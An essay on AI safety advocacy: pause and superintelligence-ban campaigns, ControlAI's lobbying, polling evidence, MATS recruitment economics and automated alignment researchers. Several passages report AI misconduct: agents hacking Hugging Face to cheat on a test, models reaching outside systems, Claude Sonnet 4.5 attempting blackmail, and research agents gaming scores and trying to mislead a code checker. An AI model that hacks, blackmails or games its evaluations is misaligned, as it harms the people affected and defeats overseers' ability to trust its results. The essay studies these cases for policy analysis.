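The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It made headlines around the world, though some were about false signatures, such as Xi Jinping's. No leading lab announced a pause. In April Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, and OpenAI had apparently planned the delay regardless of the letter. Musk announced his own lab, xAI, before the proposed six-month pause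 would have ended.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement. It was a single sentence with no specific demands, which is probably why the heads of three leading labs could sign it. Newspapers covered it widely, and eight days later Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety. But Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement appeared, so he could have heard the same warning from them.

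The superintelligence statement asked for much more. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) explains that it concerns only systems that would far outperform people at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it isn't a call to ban AI in general. None of the leading labs' chief executives signed, but the signatories were politically diverse, and much of the coverage was about this unlikely alliance. The National (2026) named Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, alongside the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

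The statement gave some politicians an argument to use at home. In *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), a Labour signatory called on Britain to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer, said Britain should lead efforts to agree a pause. In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington introduced bills to ban superintelligence. By then, an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had given lawmakers a more vivid reason to act than petitions had.

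Team Human relies on creators who already have a following. Safety groups had been recruiting such creators for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley that spring where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on covering the danger of rogue AI. In October, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* appeared with the backing of popular YouTube channels such as Mark Rober and Kurzgesagt. Written coverage included Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, but the Center for AI Safety, which publishes that newsletter, supports the campaign.

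The site advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, about half of them from the five largest channels. This total is a poor measure of support because it counts people once for each channel they follow, and subscribers haven't necessarily signed anything.

According to Diario TI, the campaign says the creators received no money for joining, though the Center for AI Safety separately sponsors some videos on AI safety. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

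The creators have different concerns. One signed partly to protect the environment and another to fight misinformation. A coalition this broad is easy to join, but lawmakers can't tell from a signature which law would satisfy the signer.

The campaigns also disagree about what would help. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that merely slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Team Human asks for a slowdown but also says it joins those who want a ban. The lab employees' letter, which had 1,386 signatures by 6 October, asks only for the means to slow down. A person could support all three, but granting the employees' request would fall far short of the ban Miotti wants.

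### ControlAI's work in the British Parliament

Miotti founded ControlAI, a nonprofit that approaches lawmakers individually. Its staff member Leticia García Martínez wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in about half a year. By late 2025, over 100 parliamentarians had joined ControlAI's call for stricter regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister.

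Both counts come from ControlAI. It publishes its supporters' names, so anyone can check that list, but it is the only source for the number of meetings. The two chambers at Westminster together have more than 1,400 members, so 100 supporters would be about 7% of them.

The campaign's most concrete result is a bill that ControlAI drafted and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by its effects. It would ban systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get round human authorities. The government would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that could go into building such a system. Officials would therefore need evaluators to tell them when a system was getting close to meeting the definition.

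Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill was unlikely to get much further because it had no government backing and private members' bills rarely become law. MPs often use such bills to draw attention to a problem.

Ministers were paying attention by then. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that controlling AI would be Britain's main goal in its year leading the G20 group of large economies, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He cited the view of AISI, the government's own evaluators, that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, and disclosed that attackers had used AI tools against Britain's welfare ministry. ControlAI's briefings may have prepared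 MPs to take these warnings seriously, but nobody could separate their effect from that of AISI or the summer's attacks.

Few people work on AI safety advocacy. Dickens, who reviewed such work for the research group Rethink Priorities, cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. Dickens thinks this is the wrong balance if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, because a field that spends 10 or 20 years working out the best policy may finish too late to get it adopted.

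### How far messages change minds

To know whether a campaign changes anyone's views, researchers have to compare people who saw its message with similar people who didn't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made a similar comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about AI's benefits.

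Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risk, but participants worried more about immediate harms than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they read. The experiments tested headlines rather than a long video or a conversation. They also measured concern in the same survey that showed the headlines, so they can't show whether the effect lasted a week or whether it would change anyone's vote.

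Election advertising gives a rough idea of what to expect from paid campaigns. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on political adverts with about 34,000 Americans, and found that an advert shifted voting intentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", on which it planned to spend up to $8 million. The campaign ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which have about 30 million residents, so the full budget would be roughly 27 cents per resident. If every resident saw an advert and 0.7% changed their minds, the campaign would win over about 210,000 people at $38 each. It might persuade a larger share, because fewer people have fixed opinions about AI than about presidential candidates, but it certainly wouldn't reach everyone.

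People who have studied AI risk may be much harder to persuade. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and AI experts who disagreed about the danger and had them debate it for weeks. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was still 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical one (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Both groups included well-informed people, so a lack of information can't fully explain why the sceptics aren't worried.

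Most American voters already think AI should have rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if these slow development. About 67% think AI is advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely voters supported human oversight of AI. The sampling error in a poll that size is about 3 percentage points, but the wording matters more, because respondents chose between opposing statements and the organisation that published the poll campaigns for one side.

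Polls about oversight don't measure how much voters care about AI. A candidate can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of voters hold if hardly any of them would change their vote over it. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, estimated that AI wasn't among the top three issues in the November 2026 congressional elections, though it may have been the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the swing against the Republicans. If his estimate is about right, AI has become an issue that can win or lose some votes.

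A campaign may achieve more by getting people who already agree to call their representatives than by converting sceptics. Team Human sensibly asks signatories for their postal codes so that it can send each signature to the right representative.

### Distorted arguments, new competitors and party politics

*Ways to buy time* quoted Habryka's worry that people distorted arguments to fit the kind of paper machine-learning researchers were used to. He thought this had produced terrible papers and confused readers, some of whom concluded that OpenAI's language model was already aligned, or that alignment researchers wanted to teach AI moral philosophy.

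Public campaigns simplify too. The article in LabourList, for example, says that the heads of AI companies warn of a risk of extinction "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. The 2023 statement they signed compared the priority these dangers deserve, not their size.

How much such errors matter depends on the audience. A voter who supports safety tests doesn't need to know how a model might learn to deceive, but a researcher who misunderstands this may spend years on the wrong problem. Habryka's objection is therefore a good reason to have only people who know the subject do outreach to researchers, but a much weaker reason to oppose petitions.

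Warnings can also attract people to AI development. Dickens believes that much past advocacy backfired because telling people how important AI would become encouraged them to build it. Altman provided some evidence for this in February 2023, when he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

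Dickens advises campaigners to talk about how dangerous AI is, not how powerful. Team Human does both, since its site calls AI the most powerful technology in history. Emphasizing AI's power probably creates few new competitors, since investors already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Governments are a bigger worry, because an official who hears that superintelligence could overpower a state may want to have it first. Hunt acknowledges that major military powers have this incentive, but replies that they would also risk losing control of their own military systems. This reply persuades only officials who already doubt that they could control superintelligence, so campaigners who brief defence ministries have to explain the control problem as well as the stakes.

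Party politics could do more damage, because a campaign that turned AI risk into a Democratic cause would make a strong AI law nearly impossible to pass while Trump is president. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the new House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the law would need at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat supported it. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, which means up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

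So far the public isn't divided along party lines. Almost 80% of Republicans support keeping safety rules even if that slows development, and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley have pushed for action. But there are early signs of division among politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders and a group of House Democrats introduced the two American bills to ban superintelligence, which are both still in committee. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original backers, wants the ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda" (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Signatures from people like Bannon help most to prevent a partisan split, because they let conservatives support the cause without seeming to side with Democrats.

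In February 2026 more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta to demand that their chief executives publicly support a pause, and hundreds marched again that autumn, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. Dickens reviewed research on protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support, though there is some evidence that violent ones backfire. He infers that milder kinds of advocacy are also unlikely to backfire, but acknowledges that he has no direct evidence for this. The inference is weak for private briefings, where a lawmaker judges the advocate personally and may refuse a second meeting.

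Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI researchers made this case against the pause letter within days of its publication. They wanted attention on worker exploitation, the use of people's data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments contradict part of this objection, since people who read about catastrophe became no less worried about immediate harms. But the results may not apply to lawmakers, whose time is limited. If a legislature spends a year on superintelligence, it may postpone a law on data or discrimination. In Britain, the delayed law is instead one on frontier AI. The LabourList article blames "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce it as promised. Team Human avoids choosing between immediate harms and catastrophe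 by listing scams, deepfakes and the copying of artists' work alongside extinction. That makes the campaign more inclusive, but treaties that slow frontier AI would do little about scams that people can carry out with existing models.

### What campaigns take from alignment research

*Ways to buy time* recommended clear demonstrations of alignment failure, partly to persuade lab researchers who found the theory unconvincing. YouTube creators now cite such evidence too. On Team Human's site, the creator of the channel Joseph's Machines says he signed because "hundreds of AI models" broke out of a test and hacked a company to cheat on it.

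That is roughly what happened at Hugging Face, though nearly all the agents were copies of one model. The investigators learned the motive from the agents' reasoning, so the campaign's best story came from work that required access to a lab and some knowledge of alignment.

Other accounts are less precise. Common Dreams described models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as having broken their developers' safeguards. Anthropic's models did get into three organisations' systems. But Mondaq reports that they reached the internet because Anthropic and its evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about the test environment, and apparently not because the models were trying to escape. Preventing a repeat would take better-organised tests as well as better-behaved models, and a lawmaker who has heard only about rogue AI might not think to ask about the tests.

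A more embarrassing case came in June 2023, a few days after the extinction statement, when news outlets reported that an AI-controlled US Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation because he kept stopping it from destroying targets. The story came from a talk by an Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, who then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment that the Air Force had never run. His reasoning was plausible, since a system rewarded only for destroying targets gains by removing anyone who interferes. But sceptics could now point to a famous example of AI misbehaviour that had never happened.

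Campaigners could easily exaggerate the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail test in a similar way. The model attempted blackmail only after researchers had suppressed its recognition of the test, and rarely even then. If a campaigner says only that Claude blackmails people, Anthropic can rebut the claim with its own data. But mentioning only the model's normal behaviour would leave out the reason for concern. An accurate description is too long for a slogan, though it would fit in a video.

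Campaigners for a ban also depend on alignment research to determine when the ban should end. The people who signed the superintelligence statement would lift the ban once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and scientists would need much more alignment research before they had good grounds to agree. The plan on Team Human's site covers restricting how new AI systems are built, tracking chips and creating an international watchdog, but it doesn't mention funding that research.

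## MATS and the recruitment of alignment researchers

Few people are trained to do alignment research. MATS (formerly SERI MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs the largest fellowship for finding and training more researchers.

### From application to research job

MATS selects its fellows in three stages. Applicants for the January 2027 cohort first described their background, answered short questions and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who wanted to do experimental research then took one or two tests of technical skill and "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Finally, mentors review the applicants who want to work with them, and often interview them or set them a task. A matching process combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' own to decide who gets an offer.

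About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached the mentors and about 120 (about 5.5% of applicants) received offers, according to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data. Some years earlier, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the acceptance rate at about 15%.

Relevant research experience counts heavily in ranking applicants. A companion analysis, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, gives the formula used for experimental research that summer, which weighted research skills at 50%, technical skills at 35% and soft skills at 15%. If an applicant's research was in a distant field, the research score counted for 60% of its value. Someone with 8 out of 10 on everything would therefore drop from 8 to 6.4 overall.

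Applicants' results on a standard coding test predicted who got into MATS, but had almost no relationship to mentors' later ratings. All the application data together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so the tests may still be good at screening out weak applicants. But MATS probably rejects many people who would have done as well as those it accepts.

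MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors, from groups such as Anthropic's alignment team, AISI and Redwood Research, for 120 fellows. Each fellow works on a research project for about 12 weeks with a mentor and a research manager. The autumn 2026 cohort had ten weeks because MATS was moving from two cohorts a year to three, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*.

Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in which they work more independently. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work. About 75% of fellows continue, according to *Applying to MATS*, and the extension makes up about 60% of the time fellows spend in the programme. MATS's *Autumn 2026* puts the acceptance rate for the extension at roughly 80%. If the 75% and 80% figures describe the same cohorts, more than 90% of fellows apply for the extension.

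### What a new researcher costs

When MATS was raising money for its 2026 programmes, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That figure is probably out of date. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The following winter's programme offers $19,200 and $24,000. If other costs haven't changed, an additional fellow now costs about $57,000.

MATS reports that 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Kidd had earlier reported that 80% of those who took part before 2025 worked on AI safety, and that 10% had founded safety organisations or teams. MATS collected both sets of figures itself, and the drop may mean little, since the two reports describe the work differently and recent fellows have had less time to find jobs.

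Neither figure shows how many of these people would have worked on AI safety anyway. In his older comment, Kidd compared a fellow with a junior researcher who gets a grant, moves to a research hub and hopes to find a mentor there. Some people who do that succeed. Let *c* be the cost of a fellow, *p* the chance that she works on AI safety after MATS, and *q* the chance that she would have done so without it. The cost of one extra safety worker is then

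*c* / (*p* − *q*).

With *c* at $57,000 and *p* at 75%, an extra worker costs $114,000 if *q* is 25%, $228,000 if it is 50%, and over $1.1 million if it is 70%. Nobody seems to have measured *q*. MATS could estimate it by following the roughly 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, who were nearly as strong as those it accepted. A group that size could be enough to detect a difference between 75% and 50%, but not one of a few points.

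The formula leaves out how much a fellow improves. In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, 32 MATS alumni credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with giving them professional connections and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. So the programme works partly as a credential, which helps a fellow get a job but may only move her ahead of an equally good candidate. Respondents chose whether to take part, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful alumni were more likely to do so.

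The formula also leaves out new organisations. Kidd quotes Marius Hobbhahn as saying that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Apollo's tests for deception have since helped assess models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Hobbhahn is right, MATS's role in Apollo's creation may be worth more than dozens of ordinary placements.

### Introductory courses

The AI Safety Fundamentals course, called AGI Safety Fundamentals in 2022, reaches far more people than MATS. BlueDot Impact, the London nonprofit that runs it, has taught thousands of people through its courses. Participants read about AI risk and discuss it online in small groups. At five hours a week for eight weeks, this takes 40 hours, while a full-time MATS fellow works about 480 hours before the extension starts.

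Forty hours is enough to learn the main arguments and decide whether to go further, but not to learn how to do research. A course should therefore cost much less per person than MATS, and a much smaller share of its participants will become researchers.

It would be a mistake to choose between the two by their cost per researcher. Holton made this point about MATS and AI Safety Camp, another programme for newcomers, which complement each other because people often go from one to the other. If someone takes a course, joins MATS and then gets a job at AISI, both programmes will count her as a success, but she might not have got the job without MATS, or applied to MATS without the course.

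### One conversation, three results

Recruitment and outreach both involve persuading people, but they usually ask for different things.

| | Outreach | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Lab staff, academics, lawmakers and the public | Students, engineers and researchers who could do safety work |
| Request | Use your influence: delay a model, sponsor a bill, sign a statement | Learn new skills and change your career |
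| Measure of success | A decision that would otherwise have gone differently | A person doing useful safety work who otherwise wouldn't be |
| Time to effect | Days in a crisis, otherwise months or years | Usually a year or more |
| Typical failure | The listener agrees and does nothing, or stops listening | The recruit can't find a mentor or a job |

In 2022, a commenter doubted that the two differ much. The commenter was thinking of conversations with machine-learning researchers, which can serve either purpose or neither.

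In 2022 Vael Gates, then at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These results are self-reported and have no comparison group, but they suggest that such conversations change beliefs much more often than behaviour.

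The commenter was right that the first conversation can be the same for a potential recruit and a potential ally inside a lab. After that, the recruit needs training, a mentor and a salary, while the ally needs a specific decision to influence and a proposal her managers could accept. A manager who can delay a release may do more good by staying at the lab, while a junior engineer with little influence may do more by leaving.

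When a capabilities engineer switches to alignment research, the benefit comes mainly from expanding alignment research rather than from slowing capabilities. Suppose progress in each field depends on the percentage by which its workforce grows or shrinks. With 600 people in technical safety and 30,000 in capabilities, one switch increases the safety workforce by about 0.17% and reduces the capabilities workforce by about 0.003%, so the effect on safety is about 50 times as large.

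### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 to 500. Because the technical field doubled, a person would now have to delay AI development by about 0.6 days, rather than 1.2, to add as much alignment research as one researcher does in a year.

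These counts are rough, and the technical one is probably too low. The author estimated each organisation's staff from public information and acknowledged missing several that readers pointed out. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 safety staff at four labs alone, or 3.4% of their employees, though she may have used a broader definition. MATS's own figures also suggest an undercount. It had 446 alumni by the end of 2025, so if 75% of them work in the field, that group would make up about 30% of the 1,100 people counted.

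Non-technical staff have grown from a quarter of the field to almost half, but training still favours researchers. Research fellowships looked set to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff counted a year earlier. Governance fellowships probably produced a few hundred. Very few programmes exist for people who want to manage organisations, run training or communicate with the public, and research fellowships rarely admit them.

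New researchers need managers and mentors. A research manager who makes ten researchers 15% more productive adds the work of one and a half researchers, and she doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher herself. In an interview with Into AI Safety, Kidd called such people "amplifiers" and described them as an opportunity that most of the field overlooks. Senior researchers who can supervise beginners are also scarce, so another fellowship for beginners may mostly increase the number of people looking for jobs.

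MATS has begun to respond, and its seven tracks now include policy and governance, systems security, and founding and field-building. But a research fellowship isn't an obvious place to learn how to get a bill through a committee. The people who improved SB 1047's wording needed legislative experience, and an internship in a legislature would probably teach more than a research project.

### Recruits who work for frontier labs

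Many alignment researchers work for companies racing to build more powerful AI, and critics fear that recruitment supplies these companies with talent. A MATS graduate may take a safety job and later move to capabilities research. Even if she doesn't, her work may make the company's products more useful and improve its reputation.

There is little good data on how many MATS alumni go on to work on alignment. In a survey that MATS published in 2024, 78% of the alumni who responded worked on alignment, and 1.4% worked on capabilities. The 2025 survey can't be used to update these figures because its categories overlap. In one cohort, 94% of respondents counted as working for a safety organisation and 100% as working for a frontier lab. A safety researcher at Anthropic could fall into both groups.

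Judged by headcount alone, MATS would have added little to capabilities work even in the worst case. If all of the 25% of alumni outside safety had gone into capabilities, that would be about 110 people, an increase of less than 0.4% on a workforce of 30,000. The 335 or so in safety would be a far larger share of their field. But headcount treats everyone as average. One alignment researcher who invents a training method that makes models much more useful could speed up AI more than 110 ordinary engineers, and a survey of job titles wouldn't show it. The risk of speeding up AI is therefore a better reason to be careful about what fellows research and publish than to train fewer of them.

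### Automated alignment researchers

AI may soon do much of the work for which MATS trains people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers was holding alignment back, and they built agents that did better than people on one open problem. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* extended the idea to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to jailbreaks. Chen did the work as a fellow at Anthropic, in a training programme much like MATS.

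For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposed a training method. It had to describe the method in a short paper before seeing its results. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. The agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

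The score measures how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closes. If *b* is the original model's score on a test and *s* the trained model's, with 1 as the maximum, the share closed is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap they closed on each test. With just two tests, for example, closing 50% of the gap on one and 80% on the other would give 63%. A method that made no progress on one test scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving on a single easy test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

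Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. These methods also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by asking 28 safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had published on the relevant misbehaviour, and they averaged two and a half years in the field. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average, but the agents and researchers worked under very different conditions.

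| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours | Up to 8 hours |
| Attempts | About 150, with a score after each | One idea, with no chance to revise it |
| Cost per hour | About $4 each, plus computing for training | $150 each |

Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 points, the best would look roughly 8 points better than it was. The deception figures also need care, because they compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average human idea, which closed 20%. Anthropic puts the agents' advantage over the best human idea at 20%.

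In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 had improved its data against the same automated audit that produced the score. A fairer test would use an audit that neither training process had targeted.

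The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to mislead the program that checked their code. Chen and colleagues detected the cheating largely by reading the agents' reasoning, and warn that more determined cheating could be harder to catch.

### Whether to train more people

The study's results are a reason to put less value on training people to improve a model's score on a well-defined safety test. The agents outperformed people who were about as experienced as many MATS alumni, and giving an agent a human idea to start from did not help. A fellow who can only implement and adjust known methods will soon compete with software that costs $4 an hour.

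But someone first had to decide what counts as deception and build tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems without such tests, and some dangerous behaviour may be too new or too rare to have any. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much of alignment research consists of judgments that people can't reliably check, such as whether good behaviour in an experiment means a far more capable model is safe. If people reward agents for research that looks right, the remaining errors will be the ones people are worst at noticing.

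Combining results is also hard. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. If copies of one model ran all five and share a blind spot, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues think both people and AI could misjudge which case applies.

Automation could therefore make some researchers more valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 70 spent implementing and testing ideas and 30 spent choosing the question and judging the answer. If agents take over the implementation and testing at almost no cost, a researcher with good judgment can finish more than three projects in the time one used to take. Training another such researcher would then add over three times as much as before, while training someone who can only implement and test ideas would add almost nothing.

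This advantage won't last if AI also learns to make the judgments. Training is also slow. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and takes the extension will finish between late 2027 and spring 2028, and Pachocki thinks AI could be advancing very rapidly by then. For someone choosing a career now, this favours skills that are useful soon, such as designing evaluations or checking agents' work.

Researchers usually acquire good judgment by running many experiments and finding out why they were wrong. Agents now do this work faster and more cheaply, which creates a difficulty for MATS, because fellows may still need to do some of it themselves to develop that judgment, even when an agent would get a better score.
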